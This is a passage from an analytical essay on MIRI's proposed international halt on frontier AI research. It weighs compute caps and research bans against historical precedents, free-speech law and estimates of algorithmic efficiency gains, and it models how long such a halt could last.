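Scher's own guess is that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this speculative. Suppose efficiency was improving by a factor r each year, a share s of the effort remains, and the pace of progress varies with effort to the power λ. The new yearly factor is then

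r^(s^λ).

If λ is 1, cutting research effort to a tenth cuts the pace of progress to a tenth. λ may be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work when there are many of them, and in that case losing most of them slows progress less.

| Share of effort left | From 3× a year, λ = 1 | From 3× a year, λ = 0.5 | From 10× a year, λ = 1 | From 10× a year, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12× | 1.42× | 1.26× | 2.07× |
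| 1% | 1.01× | 1.12× | 1.02× | 1.26× |

A ban that some people defy could still remove most of the problem. In the table's bottom row, the cap is almost stable, and even the worst case is far slower than 10× a year. But the calculation assumes that the people who defy the ban are no better than average and work alone. AI systems able to do research would break the assumption that they work alone, since officials can't interview or deter a program running on hidden chips.

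### Nuclear secrets

MIRI cites precedents for its proposed limits on research, and the closest is the American law on nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone.

Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread despite legal restrictions. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on the American design before the restrictions became law. By 1968 five countries had tested hydrogen bombs. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work.

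In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against a magazine, *The Progressive*, which planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had never had access to secret documents and pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law is constitutional, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

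One earlier case of successful secrecy supports MIRI's argument better. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. They withheld evidence that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction, and German scientists, who had mistakenly ruled graphite out, relied on scarce heavy water instead. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. A publicly known ban on publishing AI research would reveal less, though rivals might still learn where to look from a sudden silence on one topic.

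Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, mainly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Controlling these materials has worked much better than controlling ideas. This is a reason to cap chips rather than restrict AI research, though better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

The comparison with nuclear secrecy is also unfair to MIRI in one respect. Governments classified nuclear research but continued it, so there were always secrets for a spy like Fuchs to steal. MIRI wants to prevent the discoveries themselves, so a state that obeyed the ban would have nothing new to leak, although existing methods could still spread.

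### Codes and patents

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, so sending it abroad required a licence. Encryption is the closest technical parallel to AI algorithms, since both are mathematics that people can write as short programs and test on ordinary computers.

Neither legal restrictions nor government secrecy kept encryption methods from the public. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread around the world over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. By 1973, researchers at a British intelligence agency had secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic today. Academics who knew nothing of this work rediscovered and published the same ideas by 1977.

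The export rules did slow the use of encryption. For years American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad, because a company with a headquarters and customers can't ignore a licence requirement. The same would probably be true of AI companies, which fits Scher's expectation that a ban would mostly work by scaring off investment and employers. But MIRI needs more than slower adoption, because if one group makes a dangerous discovery, it matters little that most firms don't use it.

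Court rulings removed much of the legal support for the rules. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is a form of speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licence system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but they never did because the government relaxed the rules in 2000. Bernstein won in practice, but the case set no firm precedent.

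The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to publish or use an invention described in a patent application. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. Nobody outside government can say how well they work, because the public sees no sign of an order that succeeds. One known failure is a 1978 order against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested.

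Patent secrecy orders have little bearing on AI algorithms. Inventors submit their inventions to the government when they apply for a patent, so officials can read them before they are published. AI researchers usually post a paper or code online, and the government sees it when everyone else does. Scher would create a checkpoint like the patent application by requiring organisations that do controlled research to submit results before publishing them. That might work for a company with a legal department, but it would probably be harder to apply to developers like Muon's, who worked in public as they went along.

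### A moratorium that scientists chose

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Researchers seem to have respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, but they still ruled out some experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs.

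Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept limits on their own research. It is good evidence for that, but the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted only about seven months, and scientists kept to it knowing that it would end. The American government turned the conference's conclusions into rules for the laboratories it funded, then began to relax them within a few years as the feared accidents failed to happen. Nobody was trying to keep knowledge of the technique from spreading, and by 1978 scientists had used it to make human insulin.

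Biologists in 1974 mostly depended on public grants, and hardly any had shares in a biotechnology company. AI research now takes place largely in companies that have invested billions of dollars in the next model. A closer parallel for MIRI would be a group of scientists who gave up a profitable line of work for decades. The later ban on cloning human beings is closer to that, although few people ever stood to make much money from human cloning.

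### What companies already keep secret

AI companies themselves restrict publication for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The most valuable methods at leading companies may already be unpublished, in which case a government ban on publishing would have little effect on them.

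Commercial secrecy has delayed competitors by months at most. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without disclosing its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model of roughly similar ability, and published its method. Scher estimates that if companies stopped all leaks, outsiders would still have the open research community's knowledge, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. He adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and he doubts that any company could keep them from a capable foreign intelligence service.

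DeepSeek had the chips, staff and legal freedom to pursue o1's method openly. Under MIRI's agreement, it would have had none of these at the necessary scale. The episode is therefore better evidence about secrecy alone than about secrecy combined with a ban on the work.

Secret methods would also complicate the approved list. Suppose a company has an unpublished optimizer when the agreement begins. Adding it to the list would reveal it to every other company, but leaving it off would bar the company from using its own software in any run above 10^22 FLOP. And if companies only have to claim that a method is an old secret, they can pass off a new, illegal discovery as one. To prevent this, officials could require each company to deposit a sealed copy of its code on the first day. Scher mentions a signed record of code that inspectors could audit later, which would serve the purpose.

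Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw publishing any new AI algorithm, while Scher would require review of publications only for organisations and people whose work is close to the restricted areas. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would be the easiest step, and the AI companies' own record suggests that it alone would delay progress by months.

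### Telling narrow research from general research

The exemption for particular applications is supposed to protect medicine and science. But general methods often start as solutions to particular problems. The transformer's inventors presented it as a better way to translate languages. Under Article VIII, they could have described their project as an application, and a reviewer in 2017 would have had little reason to disagree.

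The reader who asked MIRI about Article VIII suggested several tests that a committee could use. One was to ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This would have caught the transformer, but only after somebody had tried it in another field. It would also catch much harmless work, since an optimizer that speeds up a protein model will probably speed up a chatbot. Another was to make researchers name a specific task and forbid broad ones such as predicting text. The reader thought the main danger was the committee itself, which would face constant pressure to loosen its rules and could easily pretend that it had drawn a good line.

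*What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers how governments could ban research aimed at building systems more generally capable than humanity, including through laws that could not be strictly enforced. From MIRI's point of view, such a law could still do a lot of good, because several leading companies openly say they are trying to build such systems, and they would have to stop saying so, hiring for it and raising money for it. Because the ban would depend on the researcher's purpose, it would do much less about an engineer who only wants to halve a computing bill.

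Research Controls officials would probably judge obvious cases correctly but make many mistakes on borderline ones. Given its view of the danger, MIRI would want them to err towards banning too much. That makes the exemption for useful applications less secure than it appears in the draft.

### Free speech

Some critics think that a research ban would be illegal in the United States. *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published by From the New World, assumes that the First Amendment protects code, but expects officials to try such controls anyway. Bernstein's victories in the lower courts support the First Amendment claim. A treaty wouldn't avoid this problem, because American courts hold that treaties can't override the Constitution.

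The draft's rules differ in how much they interfere with speech. Forbidding someone to publish a paper or teach a class restricts speech directly, and courts demand very strong reasons for blocking publication in advance. Forbidding a company to use an unapproved optimizer in a huge training run is closer to regulating an industrial process. Refusing to fund research is even easier to defend. A government could therefore impose the approved list and cut off grants with much less legal risk than it would face for banning papers.

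Scher and colleagues propose restricting efficiency research through existing American export rules, under which an employer needs a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee. Those rules generally exempt research that people intend to publish, so they would cover company secrets but not the open literature.

Defenders of a ban could cite the 1979 magazine case, in which a judge stopped publication because the possible harm was so great and so hard to undo. MIRI's argument has the same form. But the judge was dealing with a weapon that had already been exploded many times. MIRI would have to persuade a court of a danger that many experts dispute, and to justify restricting thousands of papers, most of which would each make only a small difference. Unless judges came to share MIRI's view of the danger, a general ban on publishing would probably fail in American courts.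 The Chinese government faces no comparable obstacle, so American negotiators might be promising a restriction that is harder for their side to deliver.

### Powers that governments might abuse

The free speech objection overlaps with a broader fear of how governments would use these powers. Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calls theirs an extreme proposal to "effectively outlaw promising AI progress". In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology and have used it to ban chemical weapons. They argue that one more ban wouldn't lead to totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties didn't.

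Nuclear treaties are a weak comparison for this part of the plan. They govern missiles and uranium, which few people handle, and they never required foreign officials to question academics about their ideas. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could turn some of the tools in their agreement, including the tracking of researchers, to authoritarian ends. They argue that the present course is worse, since a company that built a superintelligence and could control it would put unmatched power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This argument won't reassure readers who doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon, because they would be accepting these powers to prevent a danger they don't expect.

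The proposed safeguards are shared control between countries, narrowly written powers and openness about how officials use them. Shared control guards against one government acting alone. But it also gives the Chinese government a formal role in interviewing American scientists, and the American government a role in interviewing Chinese scientists. Neither group of scientists would be in a position to refuse.

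Scher warns that careless versions of his 28 methods could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk. Monitoring AI use has the widest reach of the methods, because software would have to scan every question and answer on the monitored chips to catch people who ask a chatbot for help with banned research. AI companies already screen their own services for some dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, so Scher thinks that screening for AI research too would be fairly easy. Under his proposal, outside inspectors would also need proof that the screening covered everyone.

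## How long a halt could last under different assumptions

The powers MIRI asks for are easier to justify if a halt would fail without them. Whether it would depends largely on how long the halt has to last. A compute cap with no research limits might be enough for two or three years but useless after ten.

### When a dangerous run would fit under the cap

Suppose that a dangerous system would take D FLOP to train with today's methods. Let L be the lowest limit that governments can enforce, and let efficiency gains divide the requirement by r each year. A dangerous run then fits under the limit after

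t = log(D/L) / log(r) years.

This is the formula from the DeepSeek-V3 example, with a dangerous system in place of an existing one. Researchers can estimate how much compute DeepSeek-V3 took, but nobody knows D. The table below uses three values for D. Its figures are illustrative, and neither MIRI nor its critics have offered them as forecasts.

The lowest value of D, 10^26 FLOP, is about as low as it could be if the danger comes from scaling up today's methods, since developers have probably already trained models with more compute than that. The highest is ten thousand times larger. For L, the table uses MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP and a stricter ban at 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft agreement now requires only approval. The lowest rate, 1.9× a year, corresponds to the thirteen-month halving time that Forethought takes from small experiments. The others are MIRI's 3×, a middle estimate of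 10×, and the 16× and 60× that come from trend lines for recent models.

| FLOP needed today (D) | Limit (L) | 1.9× a year | 3× | 10× | 16× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^24 | 7.2 years | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10^26 | 10^22 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10^27 | 10^24 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10^27 | 10^22 | 18.0 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 10^30 | 10^24 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
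| 10^30 | 10^22 | 28.8 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

With the middle value of D, a fixed cap lasts from twenty months to eleven years, depending mostly on the rate of efficiency gains. Raising D from 10^26 to 10^30 triples how long the cap lasts, while slowing efficiency gains from 60× to 1.9× a year makes it last more than six times as long. Researchers can try to measure the rate, but they could learn D only by building the system.

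Lowering the compute limit a hundredfold would extend a halt by about seven years if algorithmic efficiency improves 1.9× a year, but by only about thirteen months if it improves 60× a year. Both estimates are optimistic, because inspectors probably couldn't find everyone who broke a limit of 10^22 FLOP.

The table counts years from today, so each year that governments spend negotiating shortens the halt by a year. If D is 10^27 and efficiency improves 16× a year, a fixed cap that took effect in two years would last about six months. At 60× a year, it would fail before it took effect. On these numbers, Scher and colleagues are right to warn against waiting.

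The table also doesn't apply if the danger comes from a different kind of AI. Some of the estimates based on the human brain are below 10^24 FLOP, and if one of these is right, the cap would permit a dangerous run on its first day. If today's methods can't produce a dangerous system at any scale, D doesn't exist and the cap gains nothing against them.

### What a twenty-year halt would take

Rearranging the formula gives the fastest efficiency gain that a halt of t years can tolerate:

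r = (D/L)^(1/t).

For D = 10^27, the results are as follows.

| Length of halt | Fastest tolerable gain, limit 10^24 | Fastest tolerable gain, limit 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.0× a year | 10× a year |
| 10 years | 2.0× | 3.2× |
| 20 years | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 30 years | 1.3× | 1.5× |

At MIRI's threefold rate, a five-year halt looks feasible without any limits on research, but a twenty-year halt doesn't, even with the lower ban. To sustain a twenty-year halt under the fixed cap, governments would have to cut the pace of efficiency gains by about 70 per cent if it starts at 3× a year, 85 per cent at 10× and 88 per cent at 16×. With the lower ban, the cuts are 48, 75 and 79 per cent. Pace here means the logarithm of the yearly gain, so halving a pace of 10× a year leaves about 3.2×.

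Scher guesses that a research ban would leave between 1 and 10 per cent of the present effort. If 10 per cent remained and efficiency had been improving 10× a year, it would then improve between 1.26× and 2.07× a year, depending on how much each lost researcher matters. The fixed cap would last about thirty years at the slower rate and nine and a half at the faster. If only 1 per cent remained, the cap would last at least thirty years under either assumption about lost researchers. A ban that stops 90 per cent of research might therefore not be enough, but one that stops 99 per cent probably would be, unless a single discovery greatly improved efficiency.

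A cap might partly slow algorithmic progress by itself, since researchers would have fewer large runs to learn from. At a rate of 1.9×, a halt would last just under twenty years with the lower ban and fall well short of that with the fixed one. Forethought cautions that this rate applies only to runs held at 10^18 FLOP and would differ at another size. Researchers measured a rate of 1.57× for improvements in data and model design, which would be slow enough for a twenty-year halt under the lower ban but not under the fixed one. Neither rate includes gains from post-training.

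Both tables assume that r stays constant, but it might not. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency gains slow every year if the computing power available for experiments stops growing. If gains start at 3× a year and β, the number that sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, methods would take about 56 years to become a thousand times as efficient, compared with a little over six at a constant 3×. If gains started at 10× a year, it would take about 27 years. These are the most hopeful figures for a cap without a research ban, but β is a guess, and a limit on the size of each run doesn't limit how many small experiments a company can do.

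Governments might prefer to start with a cap alone and add research limits later if the halt had to continue. Those limits would then have to be stricter, because known efficiency gains can't be undone. If efficiency improved 3× a year for the first five years, the compute requirement would fall from 10^27 FLOP to about 4×10^24, only four times the fixed limit. To extend the halt another fifteen years, officials would have to hold further gains to 1.1× a year. If they had restricted research from the start, they could have allowed 1.4× a year for all twenty years.

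### Ways a halt could end sooner

A single discovery that improved efficiency as much as the transformer did (7.2×) would shorten a halt by about 1.8 years if efficiency was otherwise improving 3× a year. This estimate counts some progress twice, though, because the 3× trend covers the years in which the transformer appeared.

The jump from a discovery like the transformer matters more if research limits are working well. At 1.4× a year, the rate that a twenty-year halt requires, the same discovery would shorten the halt by nearly six years. For a fixed cap to last twenty years despite one such jump, the ordinary rate would need to stay below about 1.3×.

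People who break the law can ignore L, but they are limited by how many chips they can hide and how long they are willing to wait. Waiting gives them better methods but delays the start of the run. They finish soonest if they wait until the run would take 1/ln(r) years and then begin. When efficiency improves 3× a year, that is about eleven months.

If chips run at half their top speed, as MIRI assumes, and D is again 10^27, someone with 1,000 hidden H100s could finish a dangerous run a little over four years from now. With 100 chips it would take a little over six years, and with 16, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, about eight. The table gives ten and a half years for a ban at 10^22, but lowering the ban that far would gain less in practice unless inspectors also became better at finding small clusters. These figures assume that the violator can get the latest methods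 and succeeds on the first attempt. Most first attempts at training a much better model would probably fail, which would give inspectors some more time.

Officials might also learn too late that the cap was weakening. MIRI's proposed technical body would test models from declared runs, which could legally use only approved techniques, so it would learn little from these tests about any secret new method. The first real evidence might be a tip from an informant or a surprisingly good model from a run below 10^22 FLOP, which would not need permission.

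Even a well-run measurement programme would struggle to distinguish between rates of algorithmic progress that imply very different halt lengths. After twenty years, the cumulative gains from improving 1.4× a year and 1.8× a year differ by a factor of more than 100. The best-known estimate for language models before 2023 ranged from 1.8× to 5.3× a year, and researchers made it when companies were publishing far more than they would during a halt.

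A country could also break the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues call the time between starting an attempt at superintelligence and succeeding the breakout time. With 100,000 H100s at half speed, a 10^27 FLOP training run would take about four months today. If efficiency improved 3× a year, matching that run would take less than two weeks after two years and between four and five days after three. The draft agreement gives a government accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, so by the fourth year a country could finish the run before its explanation was due.

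Other countries wouldn't have to wait that long, since the draft lets them act at once in an emergency, including by force. Slow network cables between chips would also help, because chips linked this way can still run models but can't easily train them with 2025 methods. Scher and colleagues considered having countries give up their chips and chip factories altogether, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but decided the benefit wasn't clearly worth the loss of existing AI services. If efficiency gains are fast, the decision to let countries keep their chips would look worse every year.

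Political agreement to a halt could last a long time. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of nuclear missiles indefinitely, and the treaty lasted until the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. MIRI's draft agreement would also have unlimited duration. But missiles didn't become a thousand times cheaper to build in those 32 years, whereas algorithmic gains could greatly reduce the compute needed to train a frontier model during a long halt.

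### Why MIRI wants decades

Scher and colleagues argue for a long halt mainly because nobody knows how hard it will be to make a superintelligence do what people want, so leaders should prepare for the possibility that it takes a long time. They also argue that even if researchers solved that problem quickly, governments would need at least years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power in a few hands. One reader of the draft accepted that the world might need a halt of decades but thought it wrong to say that it definitely would. If decades are only a possibility, governments could begin with a shorter halt, as long as they kept research limits in place that would let them extend it.

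In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They think that nobody could stop AI research completely, and that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods eventually, or a rogue group would get around the ban. They want a halt of multiple decades rather than a permanent one. In that time, biotechnology could produce people much more intelligent than anyone alive, who might then build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

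The plan predates the book. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that both men think humanity shouldn't attempt the technical problem at its present level of intelligence, and gives uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer) as one way to raise that level.

If the method is genetic engineering before birth, twenty years is close to the minimum. Scientists would first have to develop a safe technique and persuade parents to use it, and the first children would then need about twenty years to grow up and longer to become researchers. Thirty or forty years seems more realistic. A fixed cap could hold for thirty years only if efficiency improved by less than about 1.3× a year. A treatment that worked on adults would shorten the wait, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how soon either method might be possible.

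This makes the research ban essential to their version of the plan. Someone who expects ordinary scientists, rather than enhanced humans, to make progress on safety would need a shorter halt and could tolerate faster efficiency gains.

### The case for a shorter pause

The most detailed argument for a shorter delay is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom counts the lives lost by waiting. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and raise that average to about 1,400. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. He compares the decision to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

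Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research makes the launch less dangerous. A person with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. If a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, waiting another year is worthwhile only if the year's research would lower that chance by at least about two percentage points.

In Bostrom's model, the best length of delay depends partly on how high the danger is at the start and how quickly it falls. If it starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay in the simplest version of the model is about nine years. Bostrom finds that delays in the single digits are typical across the cases he considers. If research removes only a hundredth each year from the same starting point, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little.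 But if the danger starts at 95 per cent, which is roughly how people at MIRI are said to see it, and falls by the same hundredth a year, the best delay is about 31 years. The model therefore supports a halt of decades for someone with MIRI's pessimism, and the disagreement is mostly about its inputs.

Bostrom also thinks that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before anyone has built AGI, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. He expects safety research to then progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, at its earlier pace for several years, and very slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Pausing too early could do harm, because people might decide the pause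 had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

His conclusions depend on counting only the interests of people alive now. He acknowledges that the best date differs even among them, since the old and the ill lose more by waiting. He leaves future generations for later work, but his 2003 research found that when they are counted, even very long delays can in theory be worth it if they reduce the chance of extinction. The phases of safety progress are also assumptions, and he has no data on how much researchers would learn from studying a finished AGI.

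AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan, falls between the two positions. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China would use a cautious decade to work out how to make superintelligence safe and to spread its power widely, while keeping the process reversible. The duration formula doesn't fit this plan well because the plan lets training runs grow, so there is no fixed limit for a dangerous run to fall below.

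A pause after AGI would also have to hold back the leader's rivals. Suppose the first AGI took 10^27 FLOP to train. After a two-year pause, matching it would take about 10^26 FLOP if efficiency had improved 3× a year, and about 4×10^24 at 16×. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still stop rivals from training their own in both cases, without any ban on research, but it would fail at 60×.

The finished system is harder to contain than the rivals' training runs. Anyone who stole a copy could run it without training anything, so a cap on training wouldn't apply. This is why Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds such a system.
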